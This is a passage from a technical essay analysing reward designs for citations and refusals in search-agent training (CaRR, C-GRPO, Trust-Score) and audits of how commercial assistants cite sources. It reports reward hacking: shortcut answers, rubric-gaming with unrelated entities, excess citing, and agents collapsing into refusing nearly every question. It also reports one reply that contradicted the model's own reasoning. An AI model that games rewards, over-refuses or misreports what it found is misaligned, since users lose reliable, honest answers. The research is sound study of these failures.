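F1 = 2 × supported ÷ (cited + required)

Here "supported" is the number of required facts that the answer states with a citation the judge accepts, "cited" is the number of claims with a citation, and "required" is the number of facts on the list. The table uses the same five claims as before, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and assumes the question requires all five.

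| Claims cited | Share of the list supported | F1 with a fixed list | F1 over the sentences written, others deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.317 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.529 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 0.530 | 0.663 | 0.883 |
| 4 | 0.650 | 0.722 | 0.813 |
| 5 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.730 |

With a fixed list, the best policy is to keep all five claims, and the answer with one safe claim drops from first place to last. But dropping the weakest claim lowers the F1 by less than 0.01, compared with 0.08 for the simple share.

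The bridge answer from the first section shows the same change. Three of its sentences have citations, and two of those give a required date, so its fixed-list F1 is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 5) = 0.50. Deleting the uncited sentence about the flood raised the citation F1, but it leaves this score at 0.50. Citing a good source for that sentence raises the score to 0.67. Deleting the sentence about length and piers, which the question didn't ask about, now also raises the score.

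The fixed-list F1 still scores an unsourced flood date the same as a missing one, although the reader would rather have the date. A separate reward for stating required facts, like the one Huang, Hu and colleagues used, fixes this.

### When a claim is worth adding

If *S* is the expected number of supported facts and *D* is the number of cited facts plus the number of required facts, the F1 is 2S/D. Adding a required fact that has probability *p* of being supported changes it to 2(S + p)/(D + 1). This raises the F1 exactly when *p* is greater than S/D, which is half the current F1. The citation F1 has the same threshold for adding a citation to an existing sentence.

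Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a general form of this rule for programs that decide which labels apply to an item. If the program's probabilities are accurate, it gets the best F1 by accepting every label whose probability is at least half that F1. Since an F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold never exceeds one half.

The threshold also depends on the rest of the answer. Suppose the list has ten facts and the model knows nothing about the other five. With four claims cited, the F1 is 0.464, so a fifth claim is worth adding if its probability is above 0.23. A model that can cover less of the list therefore has more incentive to guess.

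Lipton and colleagues also showed that a program that can't tell good labels from bad ones does best to accept them all, however rare the good ones are. Suppose a model has fifty plausible claims, five of them are on the list, and it can't tell which. Stating one at random earns an average F1 of 0.03, and stating all fifty earns 0.18, even if every citation is sound. A fixed-list F1 therefore gives a model that can't identify the required facts a reason to state every claim it has, whereas citation precision only gave a model that couldn't identify its surest claim no reason to cite less.

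### How CaRR scores an answer

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduces citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR), a fixed-list reward for search agents. Each training question leads through a chain of clues to one short answer. In one question, the clues lead from a charity that raises money for three health organizations, through a city, a bus depot and a highway, to a scenic road, and the answer is whoever took over that road in the early 1970s.

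An agent can answer that question without following the chain. An agent trained only on whether its final answer was correct found the road, cited two pages and gave the right answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. It never identified the city, and guessed Ottawa in its reasoning. An agent trained with CaRR named the charity, the hospital and the city of Kingston, and cited eight pages, but a reward based only on correct answers gives both agents the same score.

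CaRR scores an answer in four steps:

1. Before training, a language model splits the question into rubrics. Each is a single fact with placeholders for the entities the agent has to find. The model works from the question alone and must not guess the entities, and the list stays the same throughout training.
2. A judge model reads the agent's final answer and fills each placeholder with the name the answer gives. If the answer doesn't name an entity, every rubric that contains it fails.
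3. A program extracts the web addresses cited in the answer, up to a maximum of 20, and collects the text the agent saw from those pages, including search snippets. The judge checks each remaining rubric against all of this text together.
4. The program keeps only the rubrics that connect to the final answer. The reward is the number it keeps divided by the number on the list.

In the third step, citing a page that the agent never retrieved adds no text, so it earns no reward. But because the judge reads all the pages together, a fact passes if any cited page supports it, even if the citation next to that fact points to a different page. CaRR therefore rewards citing the evidence anywhere in the answer, while ALCE also requires the citation to be attached to the sentence it supports.

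The names also don't have to be the correct ones. If a rubric requires "a bridge that opened in 1889", any bridge that opened that year counts, provided a cited page confirms the date. The fourth step is meant to stop an agent from exploiting this.

### One graph by hand

An agent is given an invented question: "A bridge opened to trains in 1889 and closed after a flood in 1972. Its designer was born in a port and wrote a book about river piers. Which company published the book?" The agent names the bridge, the designer, the book and the publisher, but not the port. The pages it cites contain nothing about who designed the bridge.

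| Rubric | Entities named? | Supported? | Connected to the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened to trains in 1889 | yes | yes | no |
| A flood closed the bridge in 1972 | yes | yes | no |
| The designer designed the bridge | yes | no | – |
| The designer was born in the port | no | – | – |
| The designer wrote the book | yes | yes | yes |
| The publisher published the book | yes | yes | yes |

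The program builds a graph with a node for every named entity and every supported rubric, and links each rubric to the entities it mentions. It then starts from the final answer, the publisher, and follows the links to the last rubric, the book, the fifth rubric, and the designer, in that order. The search ends there because the rubric that would link the designer to the bridge has no support.

The reward is 2 out of 6, or 0.33. The two facts about the bridge have good sources but don't count toward the reward, because the evidence doesn't rule out that the bridge is somebody else's. Without the connectivity step, the reward would be 4 out of 6.

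One good source for the designer's link to the bridge would raise the reward from 2 out of 6 to 5 out of 6, because it would also reconnect the two facts about the bridge. The reward therefore gives an agent most reason to look for evidence that connects the facts in the chain, which agents often skip when they take shortcuts.

### The mixed reward

Zhang and colleagues combine this score with a reward for the right answer and call the resulting training method C-GRPO. With a weight α of 0.3, a rollout with a correct final answer earns

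R = 0.7 + 0.3 × (its rubric score ÷ the best rubric score in its group)

and a rollout with a wrong one earns 0. A correct answer with no citations has a rubric score of 0, so it still earns 0.7. (Rollouts with formatting errors earn nothing. The required format includes an explanation with citations, but the paper doesn't list missing citations as an error.)

The difficulty of the question affects how strongly this discourages an uncited answer. The table shows groups of eight rollouts, the size used in training. In each group, one correct rollout cites nothing and every other correct rollout has the best rubric score.

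| Correct rollouts, out of eight | Advantage of the uncited one | Advantage of the cited ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.30 | +2.10 |
| 4 | +0.50 | +1.14 |
| 6 | −0.03 | +0.68 |
| 8 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

On a hard question, training reinforces the uncited answer, though less than the cited ones. It discourages citing nothing only when at least six of the eight rollouts are correct. This order of priorities is sensible for a search agent, but it means the model learns citation mostly from questions it can already answer.

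A wrong answer can have the best rubric score in the group. If a wrong rollout scores 0.8 and the best correct one scores 0.4, the correct one gets only half the bonus, for a total of 0.85.

If every rollout in a group has a rubric score of zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and the paper gives no rule for this case. Any number the program substitutes produces the same advantages. All the correct rollouts get the same reward, whether that is 0.7 or 1, and all the wrong ones get 0. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale, so the group trains the model exactly as a reward for correct answers alone would.

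### What training with CaRR changed

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 2,234 synthetic questions. Both had first learned to imitate a stronger model's successful searches. The main test was BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. A judge model graded only the final answers, so the scores in this table don't measure citations.

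| 30B model, correct answers on BrowseComp | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | 12.2% | 20.5% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| C-GRPO | 17.9% | 24.8% |

The token limit is how much text the agent can take in while working on a question. The imitation stage used the higher limit and the reinforcement learning used the lower one. Rewarding only correct answers improved the model's results at the lower limit but made them slightly worse at the higher one. The researchers attribute this decline to shortcuts. During training, the agent rewarded only for correct answers made fewer and fewer tool calls and tended to answer from the last few clues. With C-GRPO, tool calls fell early in training and then rose again. Across four benchmarks at the higher limit, C-GRPO led by an average of 6.0 points with the larger model and 8.0 with the smaller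 one.

Zhang and colleagues also counted cited pages and satisfied rubrics on BrowseComp questions that all three versions of the 30B model had solved.

| Average per question | Imitation only | Correct answers only | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Rubrics with all entities named | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Rubrics supported | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Rubrics connected to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
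| Rubrics on the list | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model cite fewer pages and support fewer facts than before. C-GRPO reversed both losses but still left about half of the required facts without a connected chain of evidence. These gains are modest, given that the model was trained on this score.

The judge seems accurate enough to make the counts meaningful. In a manual check, it was right on 95.1 per cent of 164 rubrics. The check covered only ten answers, all from the model before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes during C-GRPO.

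One of the paper's examples suggests that the C-GRPO agent can still cite a source that doesn't fully match the question. A BrowseComp question describes a spy who blew his cover to a group of foreign officers. The agent noted in its reasoning that its source mentioned a former acquaintance instead, but still cited the source in its final answer.

### Which parts of the reward mattered

The researchers retrained the 4B model with parts of the reward changed. The table gives its accuracy at the higher token limit, with averages calculated from the four benchmark scores in the paper.

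| Training reward | BrowseComp | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 14.1 | 30.3 |
| Correct answers only (α = 0) | 14.7 | 28.7 |
| C-GRPO, α = 0.1 | 13.0 | 30.8 |
| C-GRPO, α = 0.3 | 17.5 | 36.6 |
| C-GRPO, α = 0.5 | 17.0 | 32.4 |
| α = 0.3, without the naming step | 16.5 | 34.3 |
| α = 0.3, without the connectivity step | 15.1 | 31.9 |
| α = 0.3, wrong answers also earn rubric points | 13.3 | 27.1 |

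The researchers attribute the drop at 0.5 to the model being distracted from finding the right answer. Since a wrong answer gets no reward at any α, the distraction must be indirect. Perhaps the model uses so much of its token limit collecting evidence that it runs out of tokens on harder questions.

Removing the connectivity step lowered scores by 4.7 points on average. Zhang and colleagues say that the agents learned to name entities that fit one isolated clue but were unrelated to the answer, though they don't count how often this happened.

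The last row shows the risk of adding a coverage reward to an existing system. When wrong answers could also earn rubric points, the model ended up worse than it was before reinforcement learning. Early in training, every rollout in a group is often wrong. The one with the most supported facts still gets a large positive advantage, so training reinforces its wrong answer.

A more recent experiment found less benefit from connectivity. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained another 4B Qwen3 model on 14,000 questions, each with a list of sub-questions and the Wikipedia passages that answer them. One reward gave credit for every sub-question whose passages the agent had retrieved. The other gave credit for a sub-question only if the agent had also retrieved the passages for the earlier sub-questions on which that sub-question depended.

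| How the credit entered training | Every sub-question counts | Only connected ones count |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the reward for the whole rollout | 52.64 | 52.82 |
| Given to the search that found the evidence | 54.34 | 52.96 |

The figures are average answer scores over seven benchmarks. A model trained only on the final answer scored 51.25. Requiring connections barely changed the score in the first row and lowered it by 1.4 points in the second.

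The two results are compatible because the lists work differently. An agent can fill CaRR's placeholders with any entity that fits the clue, so CaRR needs to check that the entities belong together. Huang, Hou and colleagues require particular passages, which an unrelated bridge wouldn't match. That may also be why their reward could give credit to rollouts with wrong answers and still improve the model. But they measured only what the agent retrieved, so their experiment doesn't show whether connectivity matters for what an agent cites.

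A fixed list of required evidence can be used to train a model to search better. On 1,200 separate questions, giving credit to individual searches raised the average share of required evidence retrieved from 27.5 to 32.0 per cent, with hardly any more searches per question. At the same level of coverage, the model's answers were about as good as before, so the reward mainly improved how well the model found evidence and did little to improve how well it used that evidence.

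### Where the list comes from

CaRR's lists are easy to write because the questions state every requirement. A person who asks why the sky is blue hasn't said which facts a good answer needs, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not carry over directly to such questions. Their agent did improve on the open-ended reports of DeepResearch Bench, where the 30B model scored 42.0, up from 39.3 with a reward for correct answers alone, but it wasn't trained on any open-ended questions.

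When somebody has to draft the list of required facts, they may leave out valid ones. The effect on the score depends on the formula. Suppose the five-claim answer adds a sixth fact that is true, well sourced and useful, but missing from the list. The simple share stays at 0.73, while the fixed-list F1 falls to 0.66. If the list's contents are uncertain, a claim's chance of earning credit is its chance of passing multiplied by its chance of being on the list. At an F1 of 0.73, even a claim with a 95 per cent chance of passing is worth adding only if it has at least a 38 per cent chance of being on the list.

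*DEEPRUBRIC* avoids some of the guesswork by working backwards. A language model breaks a topic into smaller and smaller sub-questions and finds documents that answer each one. It then writes the list from those answers and the training question from the same material, so the question asks for what the list contains. The lists have seven criteria on average. About 58 per cent of the criteria are facts, and the rest test reasoning or comparison.

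To test the lists, the researchers kept the training questions and replaced only the lists. After 75 training steps, the model averaged 67.1 over three benchmarks with the original lists. It averaged 64.8 with lists that a model had written from the question alone, and 63.3 with lists written after a search. The comparison favours the original lists, because the questions were made to fit them. It still shows that a question alone often isn't enough to recover what its author wanted to know, and that searching first doesn't necessarily help. (DR Tulu handles the same problem by adding to its lists during training.)

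One limitation of the method is that *DEEPRUBRIC* trains on questions its pipeline generated from Wikipedia and scientific papers, and its developers concede that real users may ask for other things.

### Citing too much

A reward for coverage can also encourage a model to cite too many pages. In CaRR, an additional page can only add evidence, and the reward has no penalty for irrelevant pages. The best policy would otherwise be to cite every page the agent had seen, in case one supports a rubric. Zhang and colleagues explain in a footnote that the cap of 20 addresses is meant to prevent this.

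Scoring instructions can create the same incentive more directly. The judge's prompt in *DR-Arena* (2026), a system for comparing research agents, says that "a higher citation count is generally preferred as it indicates better groundedness". A model trained against such a judge could improve its score by adding sources the reader doesn't need.

The C-GRPO agent cites an average of 4.3 pages, far below the cap, so it doesn't seem to have learned to add excessive citations. The cap may have had little to do with that. With about ten rubrics per question, it allows two pages for every fact, so the agent could quadruple its citations without reaching it.

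## When giving no citation is the right answer

A reward that checks answers against a fixed list of required facts penalizes a model for leaving out a fact, even if none of its retrieved documents contains that fact. If the documents don't answer the question, the right reply is a refusal, which has no claims to cite. A reward that always penalizes missing citations teaches the model to guess and cite an irrelevant page instead.

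Suppose a user asks who designed the Ferrin Bridge, but the passages cover only its opening dates and its paint. If the reward gives −1 to any reply without a citation and 0 to a reply whose only citation fails, naming an engineer and citing the passage about paint scores one point more than admitting that the passages don't name the designer.

Retrieved documents often support none of the facts an answer requires. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) count a question as answerable if its retrieved documents support at least one required fact. With five documents per question, 64 per cent of their ASQA questions were answerable, compared with 30 per cent of their QAMPARI questions and 21 per cent of their ELI5 questions.

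| Do the documents answer the question? | Model's reply | What a sound reward pays |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Answer | Points for each required fact and its citation |
| Yes | Refusal | Less than a supported answer, more than a wrong one |
| No | Answer | The lowest score, whatever it cites |
| No | Refusal | Full marks, with no citation required |

The reward for a needless refusal, in the second row, is the hardest to set. It has to be higher than the reward for a wrong answer, or the model may as well guess, but well below the reward for a good answer, or the model has little incentive to attempt one.

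### The break-even for refusing

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −c and a refusal earns r. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. That is more than r when

p > (r + c) ÷ (1 + c)

With c = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the threshold is 0.75 ÷ 1.5, or one half. The table keeps c at 0.5 and varies r for a model facing five questions. The model would answer them correctly with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

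| Reward for refusing | Answer if p is above | Questions answered | Expected correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 5 | 3.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 4 | 3.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 3 | 2.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.87 | 2 | 1.85 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

In the last row, the best policy is to refuse everything, which is the empty optimum again. The average reward is also highest there, so a designer who watched only the reward during training would think the model was improving.

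A model that can't tell its easy questions from its hard ones should start refusing all five at a lower r than a model that can. Its probability is 0.73 on every question, so answering earns 0.595 on average, and refusing is better once r is above 0.595.

### How Trust-Score counts refusals

To score refusals and citations together, Song and colleagues first had to label which questions were answerable, and string matching wasn't reliable enough. For example, the correct answer to a question about how many state parks Virginia has is 38. A retrieved passage contains that number, but there it refers to miles of the Appalachian Trail. The researchers therefore used the TRUE classifier to confirm each match.

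Their Trust-Score is the average of three scores:

- **Refusal F1** averages two F1 scores, one for refusing the unanswerable questions and one for answering the answerable ones.
- **Answer correctness** measures coverage of the required facts that the documents contain. If the bridge question requires five dates and the passages give three, the score divides by three, and a date recalled from memory earns nothing.
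- **Citation F1** combines ALCE's citation recall and precision.

A model can't do well by always refusing or always answering. On ASQA, refusing every question gives a refusal F1 of 26.3 and answering every question gives 39.2. On ELI5, where most questions are unanswerable, refusing every question gives 44.2 and answering every question gives 17.2. Llama 2 7B refused every ASQA question and got a Trust-Score of only 8.8, because it scored zero on the two parts of Trust-Score other than refusal F1.

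A model that answers hardly anything scores much better. Llama 3 8B, prompted with two examples, answered only 14 of the 948 ASQA questions (1.5 per cent). Its citation F1 was 86.5, which is possible only if the score leaves out refusals. Its Trust-Score was 39.4, slightly above the 38.1 it got when it answered 78 per cent of the questions from memory and added citations afterwards. Nearly three quarters of the 39.4 came from the citations in those 14 answers. Leaving refusals out of the citation score is fair to a model that refuses correctly, but it also lets a model that refuses almost every question get a high citation score.

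Song and colleagues also built Trust-Align, a training set of about 19,000 questions, each with documents, a preferred reply and a rejected one. If the documents don't contain the answer, the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected one is an answer. The rejected replies came from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. Of its 40,985 faulty replies, 13,067 answered an unanswerable question and 8,786 refused an answerable one.

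They trained models on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. To test the value of refusals, they also trained models without the unanswerable questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on ASQA.

| | Without unanswerable questions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% | 56.4% |
| Refusal F1 | 39.2 | 65.5 |
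| Answer correctness | 56.5 | 53.9 |
| Citation F1 | 81.4 | 88.3 |
| Trust-Score | 59.0 | 69.2 |

The model trained without unanswerable questions never refused. The model that learned to refuse scored 6.9 points higher on citation F1, but the two scores cover different sets of answers. It refused many questions that had no good source, which removed them from its citation average, so it may not cite any better on the questions both models answered. It also refused slightly too often, since 64 per cent of the questions were answerable.

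### Paying for refusals in GRPO

Sim and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, turned these aims into a reward for GRPO. The points for correct statements and citations described earlier apply only when the documents contain an answer. In that case, any reply other than a refusal also earns 0.5, and a refusal earns 0. If the documents don't contain an answer, a refusal earns between 0.85 and 1, and any other reply earns 0, however many citations it has. (Correct formatting earns separate points in every case.)

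This gets three of the four cases right. The exception is an answerable question that the model can't answer, because a wrong answer scores 0.5 and a refusal scores 0.

The model has to decide without knowing whether the question is answerable. Let q be the probability that it is, and v the points the model expects for its statements and citations if so. Answering earns q(0.5 + v) and a refusal in exactly the right words earns 1 − q, so the model should answer when

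q > 1 ÷ (1.5 + v)

A correct statement with a good citation scores 1 point, so the threshold is 0.4. If the citation is bad, the statement scores 0 and the threshold is 0.67.

This may help to explain why models answered nearly everything once Sim and colleagues removed the deduction for bad citations. Without the deduction, a correct statement with a bad citation is worth 0.5, and two such statements lower the threshold for answering to 0.4. Half of the questions in the main training set were answerable, so a model that couldn't tell which ones were answerable would do best by answering them all.

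The first stage of training used 300 answerable questions, and the second used 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. Training in both stages gave a Trust-Score 6.8 points higher on average than the second stage alone, and the largest gain was in refusal F1.

On ExpertQA, a first stage of training on answerable questions made a model refuse more, not less. A reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 97.7 per cent of the questions after the second stage alone and 45.5 per cent after both stages. Its refusal F1 rose from 27.0 to 63.8 and its citation F1 from 33.0 to 39.4. Judging by the score of a model that answers every question, about 31 per cent were answerable, so the model trained in both stages still answered too many. Sim and colleagues suggest that learning to answer, cite and refuse at the same time makes the reward signal noisy.

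On ASQA, training raised Qwen3-8B's refusal F1 from 42.0 to 66.7 and its citation F1 from 74.7 to 88.0. The ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B went from answering almost nothing to answering everything. It ended with a refusal F1 of 39.2, which is the score for never refusing. The first stage may have removed refusals from its rollouts. If all eight rollouts answer an unanswerable question, they all earn a refusal reward of 0, and GRPO has no refusal to reinforce.

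The reward also checks only the wording of the final reply. In one case, the model concluded in its reasoning that Josef Bican had scored the most goals in world football, with 805, but then replied that it couldn't find an answer. When the researchers added a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the decision to answer or refuse, agreement rose by 8 per cent on average, while the Trust-Score fell by 1.2 per cent.

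### When a small reward for refusing is too much

*To Answer or to Abstain* tests refusal rewards on a search agent built from Qwen2.5-7B. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the penalty c is zero and the break-even probability equals the refusal reward r. When r is 0.05, the agent should answer whenever it has more than a 5 per cent chance of being right.

An agent trained from scratch with a reward for refusing refused 99.9 per cent of the questions. Without that reward, the same agent learned to answer 49.3 per cent correctly. Under the original reward scheme, this would have earned nearly ten times as much as refusing everything, so training had ended far from the best policy.

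The way GRPO scales rewards probably explains this. If 15 of a group's 16 rollouts give wrong answers and one refuses, the refusal's advantage on this reward is +3.87, whether r is 0.05 or 0.9. Early in training, when many groups contain no correct answer, even a tiny reward therefore pushes the agent hard toward refusing. Once all 16 rollouts refuse, their rewards are equal and nothing pushes the agent back toward answering, because the researchers had also removed the KL penalty.

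An agent that had first learned from 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model didn't collapse. The first five rows of the table show its results with a fixed reward for refusing, averaged over three benchmarks. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the other figures.

| Reward for refusing | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Correct among those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 55.9% |
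| 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | 64.9% |
| 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% | 70.8% |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% | 75.0% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% | 74.7% |
| Adjusted, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% | 73.8% |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 21.0% | 69.9% |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 66.2% |

Raising r from 0 to 0.2 removed about 2.5 wrong answers for every correct answer it removed. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 removed more correct answers than wrong ones.

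The agent was also bad at predicting when it would be right. At r = 0.8, it should answer only when it is at least 80 per cent likely to be right. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three benchmarks, it answered about half of the questions and got 57 per cent of those right, so it would have earned a higher reward by refusing every question.

The last three rows use a reward that varies with the question. The researchers first measure how often an agent trained without refusals answers each question correctly. They then set the reward for refusing at 1 − p^γ, where p is that success rate and γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. If p is 0.3, the reward for refusing is 0.70 with γ at 1, but only 0.21 with γ at 0.2. The reward is therefore higher on questions the agent usually gets wrong, and a lower γ encourages the agent to answer.

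A second adjustment keeps the agent from learning to always refuse. If the agent refuses more often than its success rates predict, the reward for refusing falls, eventually toward −1. A wrong answer then scores higher than a refusal, so any rollout that still tries to answer gets an advantage over the others in its group.

At γ = 0.2, the agent gave about as many wrong answers as with a fixed reward of 0.2, but its share of correct answers was 4.1 points higher. The advantage was smaller among the more cautious agents. Training from scratch with the same setting gave 45.9 per cent correct answers and 24.6 per cent refusals, so the adjustment prevented the collapse.

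This reward doesn't measure whether the agent found the evidence, so a refusal on a hard question gets the same reward whether the search failed or the agent overlooked the answer on a page it had retrieved.

### Citations in a refusal

The reward in *To Answer or to Abstain* also has two citation terms. The first is coverage, the share of a fixed list of supporting facts that a judge model finds in the cited passages. The second is a penalty for redundant or irrelevant citations, which rises from 0 if the judge finds none to 1 if they make up more than half. A refusal that cites nothing gets 0 for both coverage and the penalty.

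The program applies GRPO's normalisation to each term separately, so that a term with a wide range of scores can't drown out the others. It then combines them:

advantage = 2 × outcome + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy

In the following invented group of four rollouts, two give a wrong answer and two refuse. Both wrong answers and one of the refusals cite half of the required evidence and no irrelevant pages.

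| Rollout | Outcome, normalised | Coverage, normalised | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer with citations (two rollouts) | −1 | +0.58 | −0.27 |
| Refusal with citations | +1 | +0.58 | +3.73 |
| Refusal without citations | +1 | −1.73 | −3.20 |

Coverage has more weight than the outcome, so the uncited refusal scores much lower than the wrong answers. But most readers would prefer the refusal to a wrong answer with real sources.

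If no rollout finds any of the evidence, coverage is 0 for all of them and has no effect. If two rollouts guess and cite only irrelevant pages while the other two refuse without citations, the guesses get −3 and the refusals +3. This reward therefore penalizes a refusal for having no citations only when another rollout in its group has cited some of the evidence. But none of the reported scores measure citation quality, so the experiments don't show what the citation terms achieved.

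A refusal with citations can also be useful to a reader. One test question asked how many miles of highway there are in the city where the Yongle Emperor greeted a certain visitor. The agent worked out that the city was Nanjing, but the passage about its roads was missing the number. In its reasoning, the agent considered an estimate of about 210 miles, well above the correct answer of 140. It finally replied "not enough information", explained that it had identified the city but couldn't find the total, and cited a passage for each point.

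Song and colleagues define a refusal as having no claims or citations, so the reply about Nanjing wouldn't fit their definition. Sim and colleagues' reward identifies refusals by how closely their wording matches a standard apology. It would probably treat the Nanjing reply as an attempted answer and give it no reward, while a bare apology would get the full reward.

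## How much released systems cite

If training had taught a model to cite only what is safe, most of its claims would have no citation and nearly all of its citations would be accurate. An audit can look for this pattern in a commercial product without access to its training, if it measures both how many claims lack citations and how many citations are inaccurate. The audits that measure both have mostly found products that cite sparsely and inaccurately.

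### Four search assistants in 2023

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat on 1,450 questions each in February and March 2023. The questions included old Google searches, new Reddit posts and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four paid annotators rated how helpful each answer seemed, then checked whether the cited pages supported it.

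| | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat left almost 90% of its sentences without full support, and its citations were the least accurate. Bing Chat came closest to citing only when it was safe to do so, but it still supported more than half of its sentences.

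The researchers found a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness. The four pairs of averages in the table give the same figure, so it compares only four products. The researchers attribute the negative correlation to copying. Bing Chat's wording was the closest to its sources, which made its citations accurate even when the copied text was irrelevant to the question. When they asked it whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution.

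### Answers that cite nothing

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counted citations in 13,929 answers from March and April 2025. The answers came from LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models on the same question. All the models could search the web, yet 30 per cent of the answers cited nothing.

| Model family | Answers with no citation | Answers with no search | Median pages visited | Median citations |
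|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 25% | 24% | 2 | 2 |
| Google Gemini | 92% | 34% | 4 | 0 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 11% | 2% | 10 | 5 |

The share of GPT-4o's answers without a citation almost equals the share without a search. Gemini, by contrast, searched and then cited nothing in at least 58 per cent of its answers.

Part of this may come from how Strauss and colleagues counted. They ignored any numbered reference that matched no page in the search log, so an answer with only such references counts as uncited. OpenAI's logs also seem to list little beyond the pages GPT-4o cited, which may make GPT-4o look more thorough than it was. The researchers measured how much the systems cited but didn't check whether the cited pages supported the claims.

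More recent audits have found fewer uncited answers in consumer products. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 2,848 answers about politics, health and the environment from ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini, and describes the share with no citations as relatively small. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions, found that 7.3 per cent of answers from consumer products had no citations. The questions differ too much between audits to establish a trend.

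### Uncited claims and failed citations

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured both faults by putting 303 questions to nine public systems. Its results are as of August 2025. GPT-5 judged whether each source listed in an answer supported each of the answer's statements. The table covers GPT-5 with ordinary web search and five research modes, which search repeatedly before writing a long report.

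| | Citations per statement | Citation accuracy | Supporting sources cited where they apply | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 1.4 | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 0.8 | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 0.4 | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 0.3 | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.2 | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
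| Gemini Deep Research | 0.2 | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |

The two systems that cited most per statement were also the two most accurate. Perplexity and Gemini cited less, with about one citation for every five statements, and a large share of those citations failed. If these systems were citing only what seemed safe, that did not make their citations reliable.

The individual figures may be unreliable. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and human labels was only 0.62. The paper gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3 per cent in its table but 40.3 per cent in its text. Perplexity's figures imply three or four accurate citations per answer, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support from any source. Both could be true only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge classed as irrelevant to the question.

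The most recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), covers Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the ordinary search results. The researchers sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and received 3,481 Overviews. They split the text into 24,060 statements and used a trained classifier to check the cited ones.

| Kind of statement | Number | Share |
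|---|---|---|
| Cited, and a cited page supports it | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Cited, and no cited page supports it | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Cited, but the researchers couldn't read every page | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Factual, with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Headings and conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

A quarter of the factual statements had no citation. Of the cited statements that the classifier could check, 47.1 per cent were supported by their citations. The classifier was stricter than the human checkers, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 56.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 45 to 69. Excluding statements whose cited pages were unreadable, roughly 40 per cent of the factual statements had a supporting citation.

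These rates depend heavily on the questions and the judge. Agnoli and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Xu and colleagues, who used simpler, non-medical searches and a different judge. That study found insufficient support for only about 11 per cent of 98,020 claims, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get into generated answers.

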